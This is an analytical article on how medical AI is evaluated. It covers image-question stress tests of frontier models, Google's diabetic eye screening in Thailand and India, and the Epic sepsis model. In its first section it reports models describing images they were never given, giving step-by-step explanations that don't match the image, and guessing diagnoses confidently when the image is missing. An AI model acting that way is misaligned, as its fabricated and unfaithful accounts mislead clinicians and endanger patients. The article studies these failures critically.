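| Image of lichen planus | Lichen planus | Lichen planus | Dermatomyositis | Lichen planus | Endocarditis | Endocarditis |
| Image of porphyria | Porphyria | Dermatomyositis | Dermatomyositis | Dermatomyositis | Lichen planus | Dermatomyositis |

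Three models chose the right answer, dermatomyositis, without the image, and all three still chose it when it moved from second to fifth in the list, so they weren't just choosing by position. This means more than a single right answer would, because a random guess among five options is right one time in five. The models may have seen the question in training and matched it by its options, or picked the disease most likely to be the subject of a picture question. GPT-5's answer can't have been very stable, since it switched to porphyria when "Unknown" replaced an option it hadn't chosen.

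The replacement images are more informative. If a model reads the new image correctly, its answer changes to match. If it repeats "dermatomyositis", it may be falling back on the old answer or may have confused two diseases that look alike. If it names a third disease, as o4-mini did for porphyria, it has misread the image. Of the 15 answers to replacement images, six were right, five repeated the old answer and four named a third disease.

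### When a right answer without the image is a shortcut

In the first test, Gu and colleagues removed the images from 743 NEJM and 1,141 JAMA questions. In the second, they selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed no one could answer from the text alone.

| Accuracy with image / without (figures from Gu and colleagues) | NEJM | JAMA | 175 questions that need the image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
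| GPT-5 | 80.9% / 67.6% | 86.6% / 82.9% | 66.3% / 37.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% / 65.0% | 84.8% / 74.9% | 67.4% / 37.1% |
| o3 | 80.9% / 67.0% | 84.8% / 82.7% | 61.7% / 37.7% |
| o4-mini | 75.9% / 66.5% | 80.5% / 78.4% | 58.9% / 33.7% |
| GPT-4o | 66.9% / 37.3% | 69.9% / 68.9% | 46.3% / 3.4% |

The high JAMA scores without images are not alarming, because the text of a question can be enough to make a diagnosis. If a question describes muscle weakness, a purple rash on the eyelids and raised muscle enzymes, a doctor or a model can diagnose dermatomyositis without seeing the patient. A right answer points to a shortcut only if the text doesn't contain enough information to reach it.

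The 175 selected questions meet that condition. GPT-5 got 66 of them right without the image, while random guessing would get about 35. This score is far too high to be luck, and matches what someone would get by knowing 22% of the answers and guessing the rest. GPT-4o scored below chance because it usually declined to answer, as a clinician should when the image is missing.

However, 20% may be too low a baseline, because a doctor forced to guess might also beat it by knowing which diseases journals often feature in picture questions. Gu and colleagues report no scores for doctors on the questions without images. They also told the models to reply only with one of the options, so the test partly measures whether a model disobeys an instruction when it should.

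The Decoder points out that a failed image upload could lead to an urgent recommendation for a condition the patient doesn't have, and that software built on these models makes it hard to check whether the image arrived.

### Changing the answers

The third test put the options in a different order, which shouldn't affect a clinician's answer. Without the images, GPT-5, Gemini and o3 lost 4 to 6 points on the 175 questions and o4-mini lost none. With the images, GPT-5's score rose from 66.3% to 70.9%, while o4-mini's fell from 58.9% to 55.4%.

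Gu and colleagues treat the losses without images as evidence of shortcuts but suggest that the gains with images may be due to chance. For GPT-5, the two changes are about the same size, a loss of ten questions and a gain of eight. Accuracy is also the wrong measure here, because it would stay the same if 20 right answers became wrong and 20 wrong ones became right. The researchers should have reported how many individual answers changed.

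In the fourth test, they replaced some of the distractors, the wrong answers that accompany the right one, with answers taken from other questions:

| Distractors replaced (GPT-5, figures from Gu and colleagues) | Without image | With image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 37.7% | 66.3% |
| 1 | 33.1% | 69.7% |
| 2 | 29.2% | 73.7% |
| 3 | 24.3% | 86.3% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 90.9% |

Without the image, GPT-5's accuracy fell to chance once none of the original wrong options remained, so it must have been using the combination of options to find the answer. It either recognized the question by its options or inferred the answer from how they related to each other, since question writers tend to choose wrong options that resemble the right one.

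The same table contains the best evidence that GPT-5 does use the images. With four unrelated distractors, including the image raised its accuracy by 71 points. This gain may not require much skill, because a model that can tell a skin photograph from a brain scan can rule out many unrelated answers.

A variant replaced one distractor with "Unknown", the right choice for a clinician who has no image. GPT-5 named the original diagnosis more often than before, in 42.9% of cases, and Gemini did so in 45.7%. (The paper describes a rise for all models, but its results show a fall for o3, from 37.7% to 34.3%.) Part of the rise is expected because a model that ignores "Unknown" and guesses among the other four options has a 25% chance of picking the original diagnosis, up from 20%. Even so, GPT-5 must have named a diagnosis without any basis in at least 42.9% of cases.

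According to PsyPost's *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions*, Bedi and her colleagues made a similar change to questions without images, replacing the correct option with "None of the other answers". All six models they tested lost accuracy. Clinicians would likely lose some accuracy too, because rejecting every remaining option with confidence is harder than recognizing a familiar answer.

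### Substituting another disease's image

For the fifth test, Gu and colleagues took 40 NEJM questions and replaced each image with one that made a previously wrong option correct, so a competent clinician would change the answer. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, Gemini's from 80.8% to 47.5%, o3's from 76.7% to 52.5% and o4-mini's from 71.7% to 37.5%. GPT-4o's rose from 36.7% to 41.7%.

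Gu and colleagues conclude that the models rely on learned pairings of images and answers instead of interpreting the images. That is probably part of the explanation but can't be all of it, because a model that had only memorized the answers would score close to zero on this test, where every memorized answer is now wrong.

The new images may also have been harder. Gu and colleagues found them with Google's image search and checked that each matched its disease, but they acknowledge that the images varied in how clearly they showed it. In another example from the paper, the original question showed a Chiari malformation, in which part of the brain extends into the spinal canal. When the researchers substituted an image of a cerebral aneurysm, all five models gave the same wrong answer, "Paget disease", so a radiologist should probably recheck that image. None of the models repeated the original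 answer for any of the three replacement images. Having clinicians answer the altered questions would show how much of the drop comes from the images.

### Explanations that don't match the image

In the sixth test, Gu and colleagues asked the models to reason step by step on about 100 questions from NEJM and VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions. The step-by-step prompts lowered accuracy for every model except o4-mini, which gained 2 to 5 points. On another benchmark, OmniMedVQA, setting o3 to reason for longer brought only minor improvements.

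The researchers then read the explanations and judged them unreliable. Some models reached the right answer while describing features that weren't in the image, or describing an image they had never received. When a model misread an image at the start, further reasoning often reinforced the mistake. Other explanations went through the image region by region but had little to do with the final answer.

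Gu and colleagues don't report how often each of these problems occurred, so their examples show only that such explanations exist. Some of these explanations came from asking GPT-5 for its reasons after it had answered, which can't reveal how it reached the answer. Still, the examples show doctors that a detailed description of a scan doesn't prove the model was given one.

### What the benchmarks measure

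Gu and colleagues also had three board-certified clinicians rate what each benchmark tests, using ten scales from 1 to 3. Five scales covered reasoning, such as how many steps a question requires, and five covered images, such as whether a person could answer without one. The clinicians' agreement was good, with a Fleiss's kappa between 0.67 and 0.90, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

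The clinicians rated NEJM as demanding in both reasoning and image interpretation. JAMA requires reasoning, but the text is mostly sufficient. VQA-RAD depends on the images but requires little reasoning, and OmniMedVQA requires little of either. An average score across these benchmarks therefore mixes different abilities, and a hospital that wants help reading images would learn little from a high score on JAMA.

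High scores on questions may not carry over to other tasks either. GPT-5 beat GPT-4o on all five question benchmarks for which the paper lists scores. But it did slightly worse than GPT-4o at writing chest X-ray reports, scoring 0.628 against 0.670 on a measure of clinical correctness where higher is better. MedVERSA, a specialized medical model, scored 1.103.

### Is the robustness score fair?

The paper's most striking claim is that newer models may be equally or more brittle despite higher benchmark scores. It rests on a robustness score that combines the first five tests:

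$$R = 1 - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} f_i$$

Here fᵢ is a model's fragility in test i, from 0 to 1. In the first test, fragility is the drop in accuracy when the image is removed, so a model that ignored every image would get a perfect score. In the fourth, a model loses points if its accuracy with the image rises when the distractors become easier, although any clinician's would too. In the fifth, GPT-4o counts as perfectly robust because its accuracy didn't fall, although it got most of the questions wrong both times.

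The formula gives GPT-4o a score of about 0.95 and GPT-5 about 0.83 when applied to the published results, but GPT-5 was more accurate in every one of these tests that included an image. GPT-4o's advantage was that it declined to answer when the image was missing, which matters for safety but which a single score doesn't show. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy under stress improved from one generation of models to the next.

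### Newer models

OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, so the exact percentages are out of date, but the problem persisted in March 2026. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports that frontier models readily describe images they were not given, including signs of disease. The researchers' own model ranked first on a standard chest X-ray benchmark without access to any images. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 kept an average of 70% to 80% of their accuracy on six benchmarks, three of them medical, when the images were missing. That share includes lucky guesses and questions that can be answered from the text, so it overstates the use of shortcuts.

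RadLE 2.0, a radiology test from Ashoka University in India, removes the pressure to guess. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* explains that a confident right answer earns full points, a confident wrong answer loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. The test has 200 cases and a maximum of 2,000 points, so a model that is always fully confident and right 60% of the time would score 400. Radiologists scored 988.7. The best of 16 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Among the models, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest raw accuracy, close to the radiologists', but not the highest score. Several models would have scored much higher if they had declined to answer more often.

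Consistency alone isn't enough either. SAIL Lab publishes results for Claude Opus 5 on 500 yes-or-no questions from VinDr, a chest X-ray collection. The model's answers differed in 10.6% of 1,934 pairs, but only 15% were right. The correct answer to every question was "yes", but the model mostly answered "no".

Researchers can also make memorized answers less useful by continually changing the questions. MCML (2026), a machine-learning centre in Munich, calls this dynamic red-teaming and says it can reveal weaknesses that fixed benchmarks may miss.

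### From examinations to patients

Even an unaltered exam question differs from clinical work, because someone has already chosen the relevant facts and listed the possible answers. Researchers at Mass General Brigham, an American hospital network, came closer to a real consultation by giving 21 models 29 published cases in stages, starting with age, sex and symptoms and adding examination findings and laboratory results later. In.gr's *Χρησιμοποιείτε την ΑΙ ως προσωπικό γιατρό;* (2026) reports that the models reached the correct final diagnosis in over 90% of cases, but in 80% they failed at the earlier step of listing the diseases that could explain the symptoms. Newer models generally did better, and overall scores ranged from 64% for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 78% for GPT-5 and Grok 4.

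Rankings can also change with the task. In a study described in EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*, Gemini led on licensing-exam questions with 97.4%, but GPT led in realistic healthcare conversations with 88.0%, compared with Gemini's 79.3%. Agrawal, Chen and colleagues (2025) warn in *The evaluation illusion of large language models in medicine* that the choice of data, tasks and metrics can lead to misleading conclusions about a model's value in practice.

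Companies haven't waited for better evidence before releasing health products. Hiltzik (2026), in *AI isn’t ready to be your doctor yet*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both introduced theirs in January 2026. A journalist who gave ChatGPT ten years of data from his watch received an alarming warning about his heart, which the cardiologist Eric Topol called baseless. As in the missing-image failure, the model gave a confident assessment that the data didn't support.

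No published study appears to compare models' scores on stress tests like these with their error rates in clinics. Tangermann's *Top Medical Journal Publishes Searing Article Warning Against Medical AI* quotes *Nature Medicine*, which describes evidence of any benefit to patients or health systems as "scarce". When an image is missing, a request for it is safer than a made-up diagnosis, but the number of patients this would protect depends on how often images are missing and whether a doctor checks the model's answer.

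## Diabetic eye screening from the laboratory to clinics in Thailand and India

Four published studies follow Google's detector of diabetic eye disease from the laboratory to routine use. Its accuracy stayed high throughout, but it rejected about a fifth of the photographs it received from clinics in Thailand and India because of poor image quality. Patients whose photographs were rejected still needed an examination, so what happened to them also affected how many sick patients a clinic found.

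Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Doctors grade it as mild, moderate, severe or proliferative. In the proliferative stage, fragile new vessels grow. Diabetes can also cause macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina. Half of untreated eyes with severe proliferative disease go blind within five years, according to *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025). Laser treatment or injections reduce that risk. Patients often notice nothing until the damage is advanced, so screening programmes photograph the retinas of people with diabetes and have specialists check the photographs.

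Most people with diabetes live where eye specialists are scarce. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* reports that about 80% of them live in low- and middle-income countries, while most of the world's 233,000 ophthalmologists practise in richer ones. Thailand has around 4.5 million patients and 200 retinal specialists, or one specialist for every 22,500 patients, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020).

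### Four studies of one system

In *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016) trained a diabetic retinopathy detector on 128,175 retinal photographs from the United States and India, which 54 ophthalmologists and senior trainees had graded. They then tested it on two stored collections of photographs. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses who used the detector in Thailand. In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022) measured its accuracy while Thai clinics used it on patients. Brant and colleagues checked a sample of the detector's results from India.

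| Study | Setting | Patients | Who set the correct answer | Sensitivity / specificity | Photographs too poor to grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gulshan and colleagues | Stored photographs, American screening sites | 4,997 | Majority of 8 ophthalmologists | 97.5% / 93.4% | 11.6% |
| Gulshan and colleagues | Stored photographs, 3 French hospitals | 874 | Majority of 7 ophthalmologists | 96.1% / 93.9% | 0.2% |
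| Beede and colleagues | 11 Thai clinics | A study of nurses' work | Nobody | No measurement | More than 20% |
| Raumviboonsuk and colleagues | 9 Thai primary care sites | 7,651 | Panel of 3 American retina specialists | 91.4% / 95.4% | Part of the 31.5% of patients referred |
| Brant and colleagues | 45 Indian sites | 4,537, sampled | 3 American ophthalmologists in agreement | 95.9% / 94.9% | 20.9% for the system, 13.1% for the doctors |

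The accuracy figures are not strictly comparable because the studies used different definitions of disease. Gulshan and colleagues looked for moderate or worse retinopathy or macular oedema, at a threshold chosen for screening. The two later studies looked for sight-threatening disease, which excludes moderate retinopathy. Even so, sensitivity stayed above 91% as the countries, cameras and patients changed, so performance transferred much better than it did for most of the chest X-ray networks.

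Google was involved in all four studies. It sponsored the first, employed most of its authors and took part in the decision to publish. Beede worked for Google as a user experience researcher. Google and Rajavithi Hospital in Bangkok funded the 2022 study. The Indian study's authors came mainly from Google, its sister company Verily, and Aravind Eye Hospitals, which used the system. Google's staff published the least flattering of the four studies, but an outside team might have asked different questions, such as how many patients kept their sight.

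### Warning signs in the laboratory

Gulshan and colleagues measured the accuracy in the table only on photographs that most of the doctors considered fully gradable. When they also counted ungradable photographs as referrals, specificity on the American collection fell from 93.4% to 84.0%, meaning the detector flagged 16% of the photographs that the doctors considered gradable and free of referable disease, up from 6.6%.

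All but three of the 1,748 photographs in the French collection were gradable, so this problem did not show up there. But of the 69,598 training photographs that doctors had checked for quality, 24.9% were not fully gradable. A rejection rate of a fifth in Thailand could therefore have been expected, though a laboratory study can't show how a rejection affects a patient.

All eight doctors agreed on only 19.6% of the American photographs that showed referable disease. A majority vote is a sensible way to settle such cases, but Gulshan and colleagues acknowledged that the detector may do less well on subtle signs that most ophthalmologists would miss. They also called for further research on whether using the detector in clinics was feasible and improved care.

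### What went wrong in the Thai clinics

Before Google's system arrived, nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist elsewhere, a process that could take up to ten weeks. Beede and colleagues found that some nurses sent worrying images by instant message and got an answer within days or even hours. Google's system was meant to give a result in less than ten minutes, while the patient was still in the clinic.

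The system often gave no result because its developers had set it to reject photographs below a certain quality in order to protect its accuracy. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor lighting. (Without eye drops to widen the pupils, a retinal camera works best in a dark room, because pupils narrow in bright light.) The system rejected more than a fifth of the images, and nurses sometimes wasted time retaking or editing them.

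Staff told patients with rejected images to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or couldn't easily take time off work. Some nurses believed the rejected images showed no disease and the trip was unnecessary. Under the old arrangement, a specialist could have looked at the same photograph, so the new system may have made screening worse for these patients.

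The system also had to upload each image for processing, and slow internet connections at several clinics caused delays that a measurement of sensitivity would not show. One nurse told the researchers that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours.

Where the equipment worked, some nurses liked the system. One had screened 1,000 patients on her own, and MIT Technology Review quotes Beede calling her "unstoppable" with the tool. Other nurses hoped to use its results to convince doctors who dismissed the nurses' own readings. Google's team began working with local staff on new procedures, such as letting trained nurses decide borderline cases.

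Poor photographs are a problem outside Thailand too. A study at Temple University in Philadelphia found that photographs from nine primary care settings were three times as likely to be unusable as those from two eye clinics, according to The Hospitalist. Screening programmes want to use AI mainly in primary care, so a test on photographs from eye clinics will tend to underestimate how many images the system can't grade.

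### A thousand patients, a fifth of them rejected

Suppose that 1,000 people come for screening, that 100 of them have sight-threatening disease, and that the system rejects the photographs of 200 people. On the remaining photographs, its sensitivity and specificity are both 95%. If the disease is equally common in both groups, 80 of the people with the disease have usable photographs, and the system detects 76 of them. The other 20 depend on a specialist appointment for a diagnosis.

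The share of sick patients found by the whole service is

$$(1-r)\,s + r f$$

where s is the sensitivity on accepted photographs, r is the share of sick patients whose photographs the system rejects, and f is the share of those patients who attend the appointment. The formula assumes that the specialist never misses the disease.

| Rejected patients who attend the appointment | Sick patients found, if 20 of the 100 had rejected photographs | Sick patients found, if 40 of the 100 had rejected photographs |
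| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76 | 57 |
| Half | 86 | 77 |
| All | 96 | 97 |

A study that left out the rejected photographs would report a sensitivity of 95% for each of these services. The last column matters because rejected patients may well be sicker than average. In India, the system rejected the photographs of 32.5% of patients over 60 and 14.9% of younger patients, and older people are more likely to have cataracts that cloud the photograph.

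Referring every patient whose photograph is rejected requires many more appointments. If 20 of these patients are sick, the clinic refers 76 people correctly, 36 because of false alarms and 200 because of poor photographs, for a total of 312. If every photograph were usable, it would refer only 140. In a country with one retinal specialist for every 22,500 patients, the extra 172 appointments could delay treatment for people who are going blind.

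Lowering the quality threshold would reduce rejections, but the system would then grade photographs on which it makes more mistakes. Darker rooms, eye drops and better training for camera operators would improve the photographs.

### Accuracy on patients in Thailand

Raumviboonsuk and colleagues tested the system from December 2018 to March 2020. During each visit, it recommended whether to refer the patient, and regional retina specialists read every image as a safeguard. The system found 91.4% of the patients with sight-threatening disease, and the specialists found 84.8%. Specificity was almost identical, at 95.4% for the system and 95.5% for the specialists.

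This is good evidence that the system reads retinal photographs at least as well as the doctors who would otherwise read them. The confidence intervals are about as wide as a sample of 200 patients with the disease and 1,000 without it would give, so the panel that set the correct answers probably graded only some of the 7,651 patients. The study also excluded people whose eyes could not be photographed, who are among the hardest for any screening programme to help.

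The clinics referred 2,412 patients because of eye disease, low vision or an ungradable image. In *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, a commentary published with the study, Yuan and Lee (2022) point out that the practical benefits remain "implied but unproven". For example, an immediate result might persuade more patients to attend their appointments, but attendance would have to be measured to show this. They add that even patients who follow the advice may find no specialist care available.

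### Sampling 600,000 screenings in India

By the time Brant and colleagues checked the system, now called ARDA (automated retinal disease assessment), it had screened more than 600,000 patients in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. Because grading every photograph again would have defeated the system's purpose, the researchers drew roughly 400 images at random from all uses of the algorithm about once a quarter. The study covers the images from Aravind, the largest partner, between January 2019 and July 2023.

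Three ophthalmologists from a pool of 20 graded each photograph. Random sampling matters here because it includes patients whom the system cleared, and a clinic that reviews only its referrals can find false alarms but not missed cases.

For severe or proliferative retinopathy, ARDA's sensitivity was 97.0% and its specificity 96.4%. It graded four of the 146 patients with such disease as moderate, but moderate disease also leads to a referral, so Brant and colleagues report that the system referred all 146. The true miss rate could still be as high as 2%, by the same calculation as for miles driven without a death. ARDA did not refer 3.7% of patients with sight-threatening disease, which includes macular oedema.

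The perfect record depends partly on the clinics' policy of referring everyone with an ungradable image. If four understaged patients lower sensitivity to 97.0%, ARDA must have graded only about 134 of the 146 photographs. It apparently rejected the other 12 or so, and those patients were referred only because of this policy. If none of them had attended their referral appointments, the service would have missed 8% of the severe cases that the doctors could see.

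The doctors couldn't grade 596 photographs. If severe disease was as common in those patients as in the rest, about 22 more patients had it. Assuming ARDA rejected their photographs too, about one in five patients with severe disease depended on someone following up a rejection. ARDA also rejected at least 351 photographs that the doctors could grade, which suggests its quality threshold is stricter than it needs to be. Brant and colleagues say each institution could adjust it.

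### What the sample could miss

The sample could not include patients who never came to a clinic or whom staff never managed to photograph. The doctors also saw only the photographs, and a camera with a 45-degree field can miss disease near the edge of the retina. Macular oedema is hard to detect in a flat picture. Since the study used one photograph per patient, it missed any disease visible only in the other eye.

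The researchers excluded photographs on which the three doctors did not agree. These were probably harder to grade, so ARDA's accuracy on everything it grades is likely to be somewhat lower than the published figure. Pooling the sites could also hide a local problem. Each of the 45 sites contributed an average of about 100 photographs and three severe cases, so a badly adjusted camera at one clinic would hardly affect the pooled result. A typical quarter had about eight severe cases, so even a large decline in sensitivity might take a long time to notice.

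Brant and colleagues estimate that ARDA has led to referrals for at least 22,200 patients with severe or proliferative disease. They apparently multiplied 600,000 by 3.7%, the prevalence among gradable photographs. If no patients with ungradable photographs had either condition, the figure would be about 19,300, so "at least" is too strong. More importantly, the study followed patients only as far as referral. To learn how many were treated, someone would have to match the screening records with hospital records.

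Despite these gaps, Brant and colleagues believe theirs is the first large report of its kind for an AI device in ophthalmology. They recommend that other companies publish such data, although collecting them is expensive. HIT Consultant reports that Google is licensing its model to partners in India and Thailand. Those agreements should specify who pays for the sampling.

### Eight other systems in London

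The best independent comparison of screening software is *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025). It tested software on screening records from north-east London, covering 201,438 visits by 126,365 people. Eight of the 25 invited manufacturers took part, but Google and Verily did not. The researchers had no commercial interest in any of the products, and no manufacturer had trained its software on the images or could see the human grades.

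All eight systems found at least 95.8% of the proliferative cases. They differed far more in how many healthy people they flagged and in how they handled poor photographs:

| System (first two columns of figures from Rudnicka and colleagues) | Sensitivity for referable disease | People without referable disease flagged | Ungradable visits flagged (estimate) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EyeArt | 98.2% | 39.8% | 96% |
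| NEC | 98.7% | 69.5% | 84% |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 19.1% | 51% |
| MONA | 84.2% | 13.5% | 36% |

The estimates in the last column come from comparing each system's sensitivity with and without the visits that human graders had marked as ungradable. MONA apparently cleared nearly two-thirds of the patients from those visits. Some of the images may have shown enough to justify that, but clearing patients on the basis of unreadable photographs is more dangerous than rejecting too many photographs, because nobody follows up the patients who are cleared.

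The English programme considers a human grader adequate if sensitivity exceeds 85%, and it aims for a specificity above 80%. Of the eight systems, only Remidio met both standards at the settings tested. The comparison is harsh because the software would only decide which patients' images a human grader should examine, so a false alarm would take up a few minutes of the grader's time instead of leading to a hospital visit.

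Human graders marked about 2.8% of the London visits as ungradable, compared with 13.1% of the Indian photographs. London's staff routinely widen patients' pupils with eye drops, while the Indian sites used drops only if the first photographs failed. This probably explains part of the difference, so good results in London may not carry over to clinics that skip the drops.

*Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* tested another company's product under harder conditions. The product's developers had trained it on photographs that experts took in hospitals after using eye drops. In India, field workers with little training went from house to house with a handheld camera and photographed 11,199 people without drops. The software detected only 62.7% of the eyes with referable disease, and fewer than a third of the eyes it flagged for referral had referable disease. It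 also failed to reject about 35% of the ungradable eyes.

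## The Epic sepsis model and the monitoring of hospital AI

Software that predicts sepsis is harder to check than software that reads retinal photographs. Hospital staff act on sepsis warnings, and their treatment can change whether the patient becomes ill, whereas doctors can grade a retinal photograph years after a clinic took it.

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs. It contributes to about one in three deaths in American hospitals (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*), and early treatment lowers the death rate. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies hospitals with electronic health records, released the Epic Sepsis Model. The model multiplies values from a patient's record, such as age, laboratory results and medication orders, by fixed weights and adds them up. Every 15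 minutes it converts the sum into a score from 0 to 100, and it alerts staff if the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen.

### The test at Michigan

Hundreds of American hospitals were already using the model when Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) published an independent test, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They took the records of 38,455 hospital stays by adults at Michigan Medicine, which had supplied none of Epic's training data, and compared the model's scores with the patients who developed sepsis. With a threshold of 6, the results were:

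| Hospital stays (calculated from figures in Wong and colleagues, 2021) | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Not flagged | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 18% of all patients but found only 33% of those with sepsis, and 12% of the patients it flagged had the condition. Flagging the same number of patients at random would have found 18% of the sepsis cases. The model's AUC was 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*.

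Most of the correct flags were also of little use, because doctors had already given timely antibiotics to all but 183 of the 843 patients. Staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment an alert might have sped up.

Epic disputed the study. In a statement quoted by Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company called the test hypothetical and said that a threshold of 6 suits a rapid-response team that wants to assess many patients, while ward staff would need a higher one. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more cases, and it couldn't raise the AUC. The threshold of 6 wasn't arbitrary, since Epic recommended between 5 and 8, and Kamran and colleagues report that Michigan's own operations committee chose 6 for its alerts.

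Epic's better argument was that the 183 patients might otherwise have been missed. Finding one of them means checking about 38 flags. If each check takes a nurse five minutes, that is about three hours of work, which could be worthwhile for such a deadly condition. But this assumes that nurses still take the alerts seriously after so many false ones.

The two sides also defined sepsis differently, Epic by billing codes and the Michigan team by clinical criteria. MedCity News (2021) quotes the objection that the model had learned to predict who would be billed for sepsis instead of who would develop it. Epic pointed to a preprint from the University of Colorado's health system, where the model was more accurate than the existing warning score. The model could still be a poor predictor, since the existing score may have been even worse.

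Later tests mostly agreed with Michigan's. The systematic review combined three studies covering 922,754 patients and got an AUC of 0.65. Little of the variation between hospitals was due to chance. According to the University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, which are the hospitals that most need its warnings.

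### Alerts that came after the doctors

Kamran and colleagues asked how much of the model's accuracy came from predictions that were too late to help. They used 77,582 stays at Michigan and recalculated the results three times, each time leaving out more of the later scores:

| Scores included (figures from Kamran and colleagues) | AUC | Sensitivity | Share of flags that were right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
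| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first sign that doctors suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians placed at least one order suggesting they suspected sepsis (antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test) before the patient met the criteria. Because the model uses medication orders as an input, a doctor who suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics can raise the patient's score. The model then "predicts" what the doctor already believes, a problem researchers call label leakage.

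In the last row, 5% of the flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 4.9% of all patients, so doctors learned nothing new from a flag. The AUC of 0.47 probably makes the model look slightly worse than it was, because the evaluation used the highest score from each stay, and a long stay without sepsis gives the model more chances to produce a high score than the few hours before a sepsis patient's first treatment.

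There is some evidence that the alerts helped anyway. An alert that makes someone look at a patient again may be useful even if the model behind it ranks patients poorly. AJMC's *Using AI to Improve Sepsis-Related Outcomes* describes a randomized test in which about 600 patients received standard care either with or without Epic's warning system. After five months, the people running it concluded that withholding the system from emergency patients would be unethical. However, this account comes from the team that introduced the system. They had also worked on every step of the hospital's response to sepsis, and they credit people and procedures more than technology.

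### The revised model

In 2022 Epic released a second version, which combines many decision trees instead of using one weighted sum. Hospitals can also retrain it on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four American health systems, all of which had retrained it:

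| Version 2 (first five rows of figures from Wong and colleagues, 2026) | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that finds 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that threshold | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out because they began too early to score | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |
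| Share of all sepsis cases found (estimate) | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

The new version outperformed the old one on every measure at every site. The old version's AUC on the same patients was 0.65 to 0.84. The new version kept most of its accuracy when the researchers counted only scores from before doctors suspected sepsis, with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.90. It therefore no longer depends mainly on the orders doctors place.

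The thresholds ranged from 14 to 37 even though every site had retrained the model on local patients, so hospitals can't copy each other's thresholds, just as they couldn't with the chest X-ray networks.

The last row allows for patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arrival, before the result of a blood count. Epic advises against using the model's scores for these patients. Leaving them out overstates the sensitivity of the whole service, as leaving out rejected photographs does in eye screening. The harm is probably smaller here because the criteria require orders for cultures and antibiotics, so staff usually recognize these cases without the software.

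An AUC per hospital visit also overstates the performance of a model that recalculates its score all day. At Michigan the median patient had 93 scores, and the visit counts as a success if any score crosses the threshold before sepsis begins, but a nurse has to respond to each alert as it comes. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found an AUC of 0.86 for whole stays and 0.62 for single predictions, with about 24 false alerts for every true one. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for eight hours, as Wong and colleagues suggest, but this reduces the number of alerts without making them more accurate.

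### Watching for drift without diagnoses

Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* reports that Epic sepsis alerts rose sharply at 24 hospitals when COVID-19 arrived, even though cancelled operations had left them with fewer patients. A hospital could have noticed this within days, because counting alerts doesn't require knowing who had sepsis. But the count alone couldn't show whether more patients had sepsis or the model was flagging another illness as sepsis.

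Hospitals can combine three kinds of monitoring:

| What the hospital watches | What it needs | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs, such as images or laboratory values | Only the data the model already receives | The same inputs coming to mean a different diagnosis |
| Outputs, such as scores or the number of alerts | Only the model's answers | Errors that leave the overall pattern of scores unchanged |
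| A sample of cases that doctors check | Reliable diagnoses | Small changes and problems in rare groups |

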